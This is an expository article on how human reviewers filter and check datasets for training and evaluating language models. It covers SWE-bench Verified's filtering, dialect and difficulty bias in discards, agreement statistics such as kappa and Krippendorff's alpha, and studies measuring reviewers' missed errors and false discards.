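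SWE-bench is a test in which models fix real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how three developers from a pool of 93 examined each of 1,699 tasks and graded possible faults from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three gave a grade of 2 or 3. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the company selected 500 of the rest. It acknowledged that the filtering was probably overzealous.

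OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of the company's models often failed them. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the supposedly verified set was defective. In one flawed task, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A reader could easily miss this without trying to solve the task.

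The audit doesn't prove that the reviewers shared blind spots. If most of the roughly 1,160 rejected tasks were flawed, 82 misses would be close to the table's prediction for three independent reviewers. But 82 is a minimum, and the true miss rate would also be higher if many of the rejected tasks were sound.

### Which examples disappear?

In the table, every sound example has the same 5% chance of being wrongly discarded. In practice, the risk is probably higher for difficult or unfamiliar examples, because a reviewer may mistake their own confusion for a defect in the example. Wrongful discards would then reduce the dataset's variety as well as its size.

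SWE-bench offers a rough measurement, though on test tasks rather than training examples. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take an experienced programmer more than an hour. Only 45 of these are in the final 500, although OpenAI included as many as it could. On these figures, about 12% of the long tasks survived review, compared with about 37% of the short ones.

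Long tasks may contain more flaws. OpenAI found that models' scores rose within each difficulty band after the filtering, as expected if reviewers had removed impossible tasks, but removing some hard but fair tasks could also have raised scores. Fine-tuning data with a similar imbalance would contain few demonstrations of long, difficult work.

The clearest figures on dialect come from automated filtering. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a blocklist used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for pretraining. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English.

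Unlike a blocklist, human reviewers can use context. But a reviewer checking for grammatical mistakes could easily treat a feature of an unfamiliar dialect as an error. The C4 figures show how large a disparity between dialects can become when nobody checks for it, though they don't measure how often human reviewers discard dialect examples.

Removing people can have a similar effect to removing examples. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways to identify careless annotators from their answers. They used two label-only datasets in which other checks had already identified the careless workers. One contains 123 people's ratings of potentially harmful language, and the other 207 crowd workers' opinions about their work. The methods often removed people who sincerely disagreed with the majority. On the second dataset, no cut-off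 classified workers more accurately than keeping everyone. The worst offenders were also hard to catch because they tended to give the same answer every time, which can look like agreement. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators with these methods.

Other experiments support discarding. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) cites one in which leaving out low-agreement examples improved classifiers on four of five tasks, and another in which hard cases in the training data made a classifier worse at easy ones. All of this evidence concerns labels, where one confusing example can blur the boundary between two categories. Discarding a written response to a hard prompt may instead remove the dataset's only demonstration of a skill.

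The cost of discarding examples also depends on how many are removed. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) trained models to extract information from biomedical text after removing growing numbers of sentences. When the researchers removed few sentences, it made little difference whether they chose those they expected to be most difficult or those they expected annotators to disagree about most. As they removed more, accuracy fell much faster when they chose the second group, which suggests that some of those sentences were worth keeping.

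*CoachLM* discusses an experiment in which ChatGPT selected about 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 fine-tuning examples for quality. A model trained on the selection beat one trained on the full set. But the selection had removed a high proportion of the coding examples, and the new model was relatively weak at coding. Human reviewers with little programming experience could produce the same gap. A project can easily check for this by comparing discard rates across topics, dialects and levels of difficulty.

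Klie and colleagues recommend finding out why annotators disagree before removing anything, and inspecting the affected items by hand. If the guidelines don't cover an unusual case, it's better to extend them than to discard every example of that case.

### When discards stay unpublished

Researchers can study such effects only if someone keeps the discarded material. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their experiment and found only two that still had usable responses from known careless workers. The original teams had lost the data for several of the others. Without that data, nobody can count the examples that were wrongly discarded or check whether one group's work was discarded more often than another's.

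*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test set whose creators deliberately remove rejected items, draft prompts, intermediate revisions, adjudication notes and annotators' private identifiers before release. Each released item still includes a record of where it came from, so users can check what is in the dataset but not what the reviewers took out.

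Projects have good reason to withhold some discarded examples, such as those containing private information or copyrighted text. They can still publish how many examples they discarded for each reason, as *CoachLM* and *Legal-DC* do. Kilcher and colleagues went further with OpenAssistant, releasing a separate file of the messages that volunteers had filtered out as spam. OpenAI published its reviewers' annotations for the SWE-bench tasks, including the tasks it removed, so anyone who considers a single vote too strict a threshold can set a different one and recover some of those tasks.

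## How often do reviewers agree, and what does agreement show?

In *PROSE*, two law students independently judged each item and reached the same decision on 88.1% of them. Because the students kept most items, they would often have agreed even if each had chosen at random which ones to keep. Most statistics for inter-annotator agreement try to correct for chance agreement, but they can produce very different values for the same set of decisions.

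### From percentages to kappa

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 examples and decide which to discard.

| | Reviewer B discards | Reviewer B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A discards | 20 | 30 |
| Reviewer A keeps | 30 | 920 |

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of examples on which both reviewers make the same decision. Here it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%.

Cohen's kappa compares that figure with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

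$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.94. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the reviewers would agree if each discarded examples at random at their usual rate. Each reviewer discards 50 examples, or 5%. By chance, both would discard 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the examples and both would keep 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Perfect agreement would give 1, and random decisions would give about 0.

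Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, and D_e is the rate we would expect after shuffling everyone's decisions together. For the two reviewers, alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, also about 0.37. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) explains that alpha has the advantage of working with any number of annotators and several kinds of scale. On a five-point scale, for example, it can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

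Gwet's AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For two options, with π as the average share of examples that the reviewers discard, it is

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_e'}{1 - p_e'}, \qquad p_e' = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

With π at 0.05, chance agreement is only 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93.

### Why rare discards produce such different answers

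Kappa and AC1 differ by more than half the scale because they estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa's estimate treats every decision as random. Two reviewers who each discarded 5% of examples at random would agree about 90% of the time, which leaves little room to do better. AC1's estimate treats only some decisions as guesses, split evenly between the options. If nearly all decisions are the same, the formula implies that few of them were guesses. In this case it implies 19%, and half of those would match by luck, so chance agreement is about 10%.

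The two reviewers agree about what to keep but not about what to discard. Of the 50 examples that reviewer A discards, reviewer B discards only 20, or 40%. That is far more than the 5% we would expect by chance, but most discards still depend on who reviewed the example, which matters for a project that relies on them. If the reviewers each discarded half of all examples and still agreed on 94%, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.88.

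If reviewer B is replaced by someone who accepts everything without reading it, percent agreement rises to 95%, because the only disagreements are A's 50 discards. AC1 also rises, to about 0.95, while kappa falls to 0. A project that monitored its reviewers using percent agreement or AC1 alone would therefore favor the reviewer who doesn't read the examples. But kappa can be low even when reviewers make few mistakes. It is safest to publish the four counts in the table, so that anyone can calculate all of these statistics.

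In *SQuARe* (2023), a Korean language model wrote questions on sensitive topics and responses to them, and three crowd workers checked each one. When asked whether a question was understandable and free of errors, all three gave the same answer 98.22% of the time, yet alpha was 0.13. For a similar check of the responses, the figures were 88.86% and 0.14. If we ignore the "not sure" option, we can calculate from the response figures that when one worker reported a fault, another did so only about 18% of the time.

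The workers also judged whether each response was acceptable. They were unanimous on only 47.83% of the responses, but alpha was higher than for the other check, at 0.30, because both answers were common. Percent agreement therefore ranks the two checks in the wrong order.

When nobody uses a label, raw agreement is 100%, but alpha is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports this result after two people and a language model checked an interviewing system's messages for impolite or antisocial content and found none.

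The law students' 88.1% agreement is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs they jointly rejected. *PROSE* discarded 1,086 of its 12,564 pairs in total. Alpha would be about −0.06, slightly worse than chance, if the students had jointly rejected none of these, and about 0.52 if they had jointly rejected all of them.

### Comparing edits

These statistics require a short list of answers, and reviewers who edit don't choose from a list. In the notice about the town pool, one reviewer might change "reopens" to "should reopen" and another might write "is expected to reopen". The texts differ, but both reviewers found and fixed the same fault. A third reviewer might leave that sentence alone and add a line about the café. A project could measure whether reviewers saw a problem, saw it in the same place, or fixed it in the same way, and each measure would give a different rate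 of agreement.

Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Metag*, measured the first two for a related task. Annotators read a peer reviewer's request about a scientific paper and the authors' reply. They then compared the old and new manuscripts and selected the changes that carried out the request. Two of the eleven annotators independently handled each of 575 requests.

Both annotators found at least one relevant change for 404 requests, neither found any for 59, and only one did for the other 112. They therefore agreed on whether there was anything to select for 80.5% of requests. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.047 to 0.601, with a mean of 0.369. The mean is almost the same as the kappa in the invented case, even though raw agreement was much lower.

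The two people selected exactly the same set of changes only 37% of the time. Sundar and colleagues also measured partial overlap using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of changes that both people selected divided by the number that at least one of them selected. If one person selects changes 1, 2 and 3 and the other selects 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four changes, so the similarity is 50%. The average similarity was 50.1%.

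The annotators chose from changes that software had already found. Reviewers who write their own edits would probably match exactly even less often. However, each request in the finished dataset matched 6.7 changes on average. If the software split one revision into several pieces, an annotator who missed one piece would count as disagreeing about the whole set.

The finished dataset contains only the changes that both people selected. This rule keeps out mistakes that only one person made, but it also drops any correct selection that the other person overlooked.

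### Agreement on human-written text

The most useful figure for peer review would be how often two people agree when they independently judge the quality of the same human-written responses. Such figures are hard to find, perhaps because projects often assign only one reviewer to each example.

In *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), two annotators looked at 200 recorded phone tasks and decided at each step whether an automated assistant should stop and contact the user. If so, they wrote the message it should send. Their kappa on whether a message was needed was 0.64. Wherever both wrote one, the researchers judged that the two messages meant the same thing.

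This is encouraging, but these messages had a narrow purpose. Two people who agree that an assistant must ask which of two flights to book will probably write much the same question. They have far more freedom when they explain a legal rule or write a poem. The researchers also judged messages from their own dataset, and agreement on meaning doesn't show whether independent reviewers would agree on quality.

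People can agree well when classifying human-written messages by type. In *Information Seeking in the Spirit of Learning* (2020), crowd workers wrote conversations, and annotators then labelled the purpose of each message. Two annotators labelled each of 4,408 conversations, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.834.

| What people judged | Who wrote the text | Who judged it | Agreement |
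|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of each message, in *Information Seeking in the Spirit of Learning* | Crowd workers | Two annotators per conversation | Alpha 0.83 |
| Whether an assistant should contact its user, in *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* | None, since the material was phone activity | Two annotators | Kappa 0.64 |
| How two sentences are related, in *WANLI* | A language model | Two crowd workers per pair | Kappa 0.60 |
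| Whether a request led to any change, in *Metag* | Scientists | Two of eleven annotators | Kappa 0.37 |
| Whether a response is acceptable, in *SQuARe* | A language model | Three crowd workers | Alpha 0.30 |
| Whether a response is appropriate and free of errors, in *SQuARe* | A language model | Three crowd workers | Alpha 0.14 |

The two judgments of response quality have the lowest agreement figures, but the table can't be used to rank tasks by difficulty because the annotators, their training and the frequency of each answer also differed.

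For the same reason, no single cut-off suits every project. By a common convention, an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one above 0.667 allows tentative conclusions. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) quotes the researchers Craggs and Wood, who warn that people apply these thresholds because they want a simple system, despite repeated advice that the thresholds don't suit all studies. The two reviewers in the worked case disagree on only 6% of examples, but their alpha would fall below both thresholds.

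### How procedure changes the figure

Reviewers can learn to agree. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) asked seven clinical trainees to rate language models' replies to people seeking counselling. The trainees used 20 criteria, such as how directive a reply was and whether its empathy was accurate. Three experts who had designed the criteria agreed on reference ratings. After a first round, the trainees attended a workshop about their disagreements, then rated a second round on their own. Each trainee gave 400 ratings per round, apart from a few that were missing.

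| Trainee | Match with experts, first round | Match with experts, second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% |

The team excluded the seventh trainee and reported an average gain of 4.6 percentage points for the other six. The average gain for all seven was 3.8 points. The trainee with the lowest first-round score improved by 7.8 points, so a project that dismissed people after one test would have lost a reviewer who could be taught.

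It's unclear how much of the gain came from the workshop, because there was no comparison group that only practised. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the two rounds used the same messages. Trainees could have remembered answers they had discussed if the messages were the same, or the second set may have been easier if they were different. For six criteria, Badawi and colleagues counted certain neighbouring scores as the same. Without this allowance, average agreement between the six remaining trainees would have been 69.3% instead of 75.6%.

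Clearer guidelines can have a larger effect. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had people search tweets for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. In one of their training examples, a person refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, leaving unstated the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility. In the first practice set, alpha for whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.018, hardly better than chance. The researchers then required annotators to write out each argument, and later defined more precisely which topics counted. By the third set, alpha had risen to 0.454. It fell to 0.310 in the fourth, a drop the researchers attribute to one annotator whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set.

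During the main work, alpha for the full set of labels ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, although the guidelines stayed the same. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this mainly to who annotated each batch, since one group of three had much higher agreement than the others. But another group of three had an alpha of 0.544 on one batch and 0.324 on another, so differences between annotators can't explain all of the variation.

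Two validators then read the original annotations and either chose the soundest one or wrote their own. They agreed with the original annotators more often than those annotators had agreed with one another. Because the validators had seen the majority's answers before deciding, Pastor and Oostdijk do not treat this shift towards the majority as evidence that it was right, and they calculated agreement from the original annotations alone.

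For the same reason, when reviewers accept 95% of examples, the figure is not comparable with 95% agreement between two people who worked separately.

Agreement can also rise because researchers remove the scores that disagree. For *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Mechanical Turk workers gave each dialogue reply four scores, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.431. After the researchers removed outlying scores, about one per reply, alpha rose to 0.815.

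Some of those scores were surely careless, but the method would raise alpha even if every reviewer scored at random. Suppose four reviewers each toss a coin to accept or reject each reply. Their expected alpha is 0. If we delete the odd vote out whenever the split is three to one, and any one vote otherwise, the expected alpha rises to 0.5.

The choice of items can also lower agreement. In *SQuARe*, alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28 as the team deliberately sent workers more ambiguous responses in later rounds, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the workers became less careful.

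### Telling errors from differences of opinion

Reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. *EVADE* (2025) uses the term "human label variation" for cases in which annotators give the same item different but plausible labels. Trying to correct these labels wastes money, but other disagreements come from mistakes, which will stay in the data if a project treats every disagreement as a matter of opinion.

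In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labelling errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, choosing one or more labels per pair and explaining each choice in one sentence. They wrote 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They may not have recognised their own.

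The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation. On one pair, the first sentence said that the price of a newspaper insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that it could be as much as $5. The annotators gave all three possible labels:

- One person thought the second sentence followed from the first. All four later rejected this explanation, including the person who wrote it.
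- Two people thought the first sentence left the question open, because it gave no maximum price. All four accepted both explanations.
- One person saw a contradiction between 5 cents and $5. That person later rejected the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it.

Under the researchers' rule, the first and third labels are errors. If most of the other annotators had decided instead, the contradiction would have remained. A rule based on self-correction allows for each person's own reading, but it misses a mistake that someone makes twice and discards a defensible label if the annotator who gave it changes their mind.

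Annotators later rejected about 11% of their own explanations. They had given the 500 pairs 878 different labels, of which 129 were errors by the researchers' rule. Agreement on the original labels, measured by alpha, was 0.35. Removing what annotators had rejected in their own work raised alpha to 0.50, while removing instead what their peers had rejected raised it to 0.69. Much of the larger rise is unsurprising, since peers had approved the labels that remained. Even then, pairs had an average of 1.28 labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had drawn the pairs from a collection of known disagreements, so these rates don't apply to ordinary data.

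*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the same judgments and finds that acceptance depended more on who judged an explanation than on who wrote it. In the model, a typical explanation has about a 90% chance of acceptance. That chance falls to about 76% with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and rises to about 97% with a judge one standard deviation more lenient. The same difference between writers changes the chance only from about 89% to 92%.

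In this dataset, whether an explanation was accepted depended far more on who judged it than on who wrote it. Some pairs of annotators were also consistently more or less likely to accept each other's reasoning. With only four annotators, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, and a project with less uniform writers might find that the writer matters more. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also examined these annotators, found that they used the three labels at different rates, and concluded that they were not interchangeable.

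Chew and colleagues found that people departed from the consensus much more often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, yet were less likely to reject their own annotations on the ambiguous items. We'd expect this if they were defending a reasonable reading rather than making slips, but stubbornness or a shared misunderstanding of the guidelines could also produce this pattern.

Keeping real differences of opinion in the data may help a model. Pastor and Oostdijk trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities estimated from all the annotators' labels. The second found 36 of the 51 tweets with enthymemes in the test set, compared with 31 for the first. They call the result preliminary because the margin is small and they had also changed the training method. The result also concerns labels, whereas a dataset of written responses can already preserve differences of opinion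 by including more than one good response to a prompt.

### Agreement is not correctness

If every example in the worked case has one right decision, exactly one reviewer is wrong on each of the 60 examples where they disagree. That makes at least 60 errors in 2,000 decisions, so the reviewers' average error rate is at least 3%.

The calculation gives no upper limit. The 920 examples that both reviewers kept could include no defective ones or 200, and every agreement statistic would be the same, because the formulas don't account for whether the reviewers' decisions were correct. For example, two reviewers who both skipped the arithmetic would make the same wrong decision about the response that gave a mean of 6.4.

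A reviewer can be correct without agreeing with anyone else. If one reviewer discards exactly the 50 defective examples and another discards 50 at random, kappa will be close to 0, although the first reviewer has made no mistakes. Only a competent third reviewer might help show which of them to trust. When an example has two reasonable readings, perfect agreement would mean that somebody had suppressed one of them.

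Low agreement is still a good reason to look at the disputed examples and the guidelines, as the enthymeme project did during training. But to find out how often reviewers are wrong, a project needs examples with known defects.

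## How many errors do reviewers miss or introduce?

A project can create examples with known defects by planting errors in sound ones. Suppose it plants an error in each of 50 examples and mixes them into a reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer catches 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The estimate applies only to the kind of error planted, which may be easier or harder to spot than writers' real mistakes. It also doesn't cover false discards, unless the batch includes examples that the project knows to be sound.

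A second independent review can reveal real errors that the first reviewer missed. Take the two invented reviewers who each discarded 50 of 1,000 examples, 20 of them in common, and suppose all their discards were correct. Reviewer B then found 20 of the 50 defective examples that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B finds 40% of defective examples in general, and found 50, there must be about 125 in total:

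$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{50 \times 50}{20} = 125$$

The reviewers found 80 defective examples between them, so about 45 of the 920 that both kept are defective. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The formula assumes that every discard is correct and that the reviewers' findings are independent. False discards rarely coincide, so they push the estimate up. Errors that neither reviewer can see push it down, because no count includes them.

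A project can also compare reviewers' decisions with the final decisions of an expert or committee. This measures missed errors and false discards together, but the final decisions may also be wrong. The expert or committee often starts from the reviewers' decisions, and if it rarely changes them, the reviewers will look more accurate than they are.

### Bugs planted in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI planted errors on a large scale. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They could consult a critic, a language model that comments on faults in an answer, and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably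 harder to find.

Other contractors then reviewed the programs and wrote down the problems they saw. These reviewers came from the pool of people who produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. The median review took about 50 minutes.

To score the reviews, contractors read the description of the planted bug and rated whether each review had identified it. They saw four reviews at a time, didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one, and never rated their own. Contractors agreed much more on this question than on which of two reviews was better overall, which is a major reason to plant errors.

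Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained as a critic, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues read some of the contractors' reviews to find out why. The main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. Some also lacked necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers thought some people could surely outperform the models, but considered these contractors representative of the ones OpenAI used.

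The planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than those in a second set, made up of ChatGPT's own mistakes that contractors had noticed during ordinary work. Neither set shows how often a contractor catches a typical mistake, because people made the first set difficult on purpose and the second leaves out every mistake the original contractor overlooked. The selection of planted bugs favoured ones that a model had sometimes missed, so it can't explain why the models did better.

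One of ChatGPT's own mistakes was serious but easy for a reviewer to miss. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-old". The code looks correct, and it would pass a test with a file in an obviously different folder. CriticGPT pointed out the flaw but also exaggerated several lesser issues.

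The critic models raised invented or trivial problems far more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or add to them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these results are now mainly useful as a measure of how well people review.

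In a separate experiment, the researchers used automatic tests, not human opinion, to determine which answer was right. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and comments from an early critic made no significant difference.

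### What happened to the "flawless" responses

The same paper gives two figures from conditions closer to ordinary review, because nobody had planted errors in the responses. The researchers took responses from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor rated such responses without help, 6% got ratings about as low as those given when a critic had helped expose a serious problem. In the other part of the experiment, CriticGPT first looked for problems, and contractors then reviewed only the responses in which it had reported one. In 24% of these, the contractors, who could see its comments, confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating.

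The 6% and the 24% have different denominators, so they don't show that the critic helped people find four times as many errors. The 6% is a share of all the "flawless" responses that a second contractor rated, and the 24% is a share of those that the critic had flagged. Out of 1,000 responses, a second contractor working alone would rate about 60 poorly. If the critic flagged 100 of the 1,000, contractors would confirm serious problems in 24. If it flagged 250, they would confirm 60, the same number as without the critic, and if it flagged 500, they would confirm 120. McAleese and colleagues don't give the share of responses that the critic flagged.

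The 6% describes the errors left among the responses that the first contractor had approved, so it is closer to a residual error rate. It doesn't give the share of errors that the contractor missed, because someone who approved 60 bad responses might have caught 600 others or none.

Even as a residual error rate, 6% could be too low or too high. If the second contractor catches only 60% of serious problems, the true rate is about 10%. But some of the poor ratings may come from stricter standards rather than real errors. This is a particular concern because contractors often disagreed about the quality of responses when nobody had pointed out a specific fault.

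### A committee checks the reviewers

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, tracked labels through an initial annotation, a review by one person and a final check by a committee. The labels were for images rather than text. People recorded how badly a hurricane or other disaster had damaged each building, using 74,128 views of buildings from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites. Of the 187 annotators, 179 were school students, who volunteered at outreach events and received community service hours. They had a lesson of about seven minutes, then about 45 minutes of supervised practice. The median time per building, or part of one, was two seconds or less.

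One reviewer then approved, edited or rejected the labels in each image. If the reviewer rejected them, another annotator started again. Finally, the committee inspected every building and changed 6.85% of the reviewed labels for images from drones, 14.05% for those from crewed aircraft and 20.86% for those from satellites.

These percentages combine errors that the reviewer missed with errors that the reviewer introduced. Manzini and colleagues also report how often the committee accepted reviewers' changes and how often it altered labels they had left alone, for the two kinds of image whose original labels survived. From those figures we can estimate what happened to 1,000 typical labels:

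| What the reviewer and committee did | Crewed aircraft | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed the label and the committee agreed | 129 | 178 |
| Reviewer changed it and the committee restored the original | 13 | 24 |
| Reviewer changed it and the committee chose another label | 13 | 28 |
| Reviewer left it alone and the committee changed it | 114 | 156 |
| Neither changed it | 731 | 614 |

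If the committee was right, reviewers properly corrected only about half of the wrong labels. They changed only about 2% of the correct labels to wrong ones for crewed aircraft, and 4% for satellites. Most of the remaining errors were therefore ones that reviewers had let through, just as the OpenAI contractors fell short mainly by making too few comments.

But the committee can also be wrong. Its members looked at the same kind of image as the reviewers, not at the buildings themselves, and satellite images may be too coarse to show the damage. They could also see the existing labels and may have let doubtful ones stand, which would make the reviewers look more accurate. For these reasons, Manzini and colleagues use the word "revisions" instead of "errors".

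Software also changed some labels before the committee saw them. Buildings often straddled the edge of an image, so annotators labelled the parts separately, and the software gave the whole building the most severe label among its parts. Some of the committee's revisions must have corrected the software's labels rather than reviewers' errors. Most can't have, because correcting the software would mean lowering the damage level, and the committee raised the level more often than it lowered it for all three kinds of image.

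The drone, aircraft and satellite images covered different sets of disasters and had different annotators, so the study can't isolate the effect of image sharpness. It also can't provide an error rate for reviewers of written responses, who have to consider much more than a building's level of damage. But it does show that one review step, even one that sounds careful, can miss many errors when the first annotations were made quickly and the material was hard to judge.

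### False alarms

Reviewers who remove sound examples do the most damage when the data is already good. Let *d* be the share of defective examples, *c* the share of those that a reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound examples that the reviewer wrongly discards. The share of discards that are correct is then

$$\frac{dc}{dc + (1-d)f}$$

The voting rules assume that a reviewer discards 60% of defective examples and 5% of good ones. At those rates, about 57% of discards are correct when 10% of the examples are defective, but only about 11% are correct when 1% are defective. The share falls because an equally careful reviewer has far fewer real errors to find.

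Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, describe a dataset for checking claims about images. OpenAI's GPT-4o read articles by professional fact-checkers and extracted details such as where and when a photo was taken. The researchers paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific £9 an hour to compare these details with the articles. All 79 workers had a 99% approval rate on earlier tasks, but the researchers excluded 33 of them for failing more than five of the 15 attention checks.

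Two of the remaining workers checked each detail. At least one objected to 24.2% of the details, and both objected to 3.4%. Because the workers' agreement was modest, the researchers checked the whole test set themselves and found that only 0.7% of the details were wrong or partly wrong.

On average, each worker objected to about 14% of the details. If 0.7% is also the true error rate for the sample they checked, at most one objection in 20 was justified. The justified share may be higher, because in many objections workers said that GPT-4o had found no information when the article contained some, and it isn't clear whether the 0.7% includes such omissions. Without those objections, each worker still objected to about 6% of the details on average, and at least seven in eight of the remaining objections were false alarms.

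The researchers were checking their own dataset and may have been lenient, but some of the workers' mistakes are clear. In one case, a photo of a protest in Dhaka had circulated with the claim that it showed a protest in Kerala. GPT-4o correctly recorded the Kerala protest as the claimed event, but both workers marked this as wrong, presumably because they confused the claimed event with the one in the photo.

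If the project had let either worker remove a detail, it would have lost nearly a quarter of the details when fewer than 1% needed removing. Requiring both workers to object would have removed 3.4%. The best voting rule therefore depends on how good the data is before review.

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a decision much like assigning a discard label to human-written text. Annotators were selecting items for a test of how well models review scientific papers. Each item pairs a reviewer's criticism of a paper with the authors' reply. Two annotators independently decided whether to keep each of 2,000 pairs. To qualify, the reply had to address the criticism and propose a concrete revision. For example, "We will improve the discussion" was too vague, while a promise to add a particular experiment could qualify. A third person settled disagreements,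 and the project kept 1,000 pairs.

The researchers scored the annotators' initial decisions against the final ones. Precision, the share of pairs an annotator kept that were also in the final selection, averaged 0.93. Recall, the share of the final selection that an annotator had kept, averaged 0.86. At these rates, an annotator would keep 860 of the 1,000 pairs that belong in the test, wrongly discard the other 140, and keep about 65 of the 1,000 that don't belong. Annotators were told to leave out borderline pairs by default, so it makes sense that false discards outnumbered missed errors by about two to one.

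The third person's final decisions must have gone against both annotators on some pairs, perhaps because the third person also dealt with borderline cases and disputes over which part of the reply to mark. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.84, which here means that they disagreed on about 8% of pairs. If the third person had only settled those disagreements, each annotator would have differed from the final decision on about half of those pairs, or 4% of the total. The actual figure was about 10%.

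This is the only one of these studies that measures both false discards and missed errors in the same keep-or-discard decision. But it would be unwise to extend its numbers to fine-tuning data, because annotators had to apply a few explicit criteria to a short exchange and didn't need to judge whether everything in it was true.

### When the reviewer has to do the repair

Reviewers who edit can introduce errors, as the workers on *WANLI* did when they simplified sentences too much. Reviewers who edit may also have a reason to overlook faults, since they have to repair each one they report.

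Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, separated these two jobs. Their dataset, made for the chip company Nvidia, is used to train models to criticise and improve responses. Models wrote the responses, mostly to prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. Three to five annotators gave feedback on each response in two to ten sentences, and people from a separate pool then edited responses according to that feedback. The team left out responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing worth improving, and those that most found unhelpful, because an editor would have had to write a new one.

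In the early stages, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. One response explained "tourism marriage", or travelling somewhere to get married. According to the feedback, a point about couples having "unique experiences" was too generic to include. A good edit removed that point and changed nothing else, while a bad edit also deleted a point about the local economy and added a paragraph about the legal side of marrying abroad.

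The editors might have been right to add or remove those passages, so the research team inspected a sample of their disagreements with the feedback. The team judged that the people who wrote the feedback were right much more often, but it doesn't give a percentage or describe how it chose the sample.

*HelpSteer3* includes 3,274 responses, all general or scientific, for which the team had both a bad edit and a later one that followed the feedback. The set of finished edits has 6,044 responses of those kinds, so bad edits were evidently widespread, although the two sets were filtered differently and the numbers don't give an exact rate. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Individual edits varied so much that length alone wouldn't identify a bad one.

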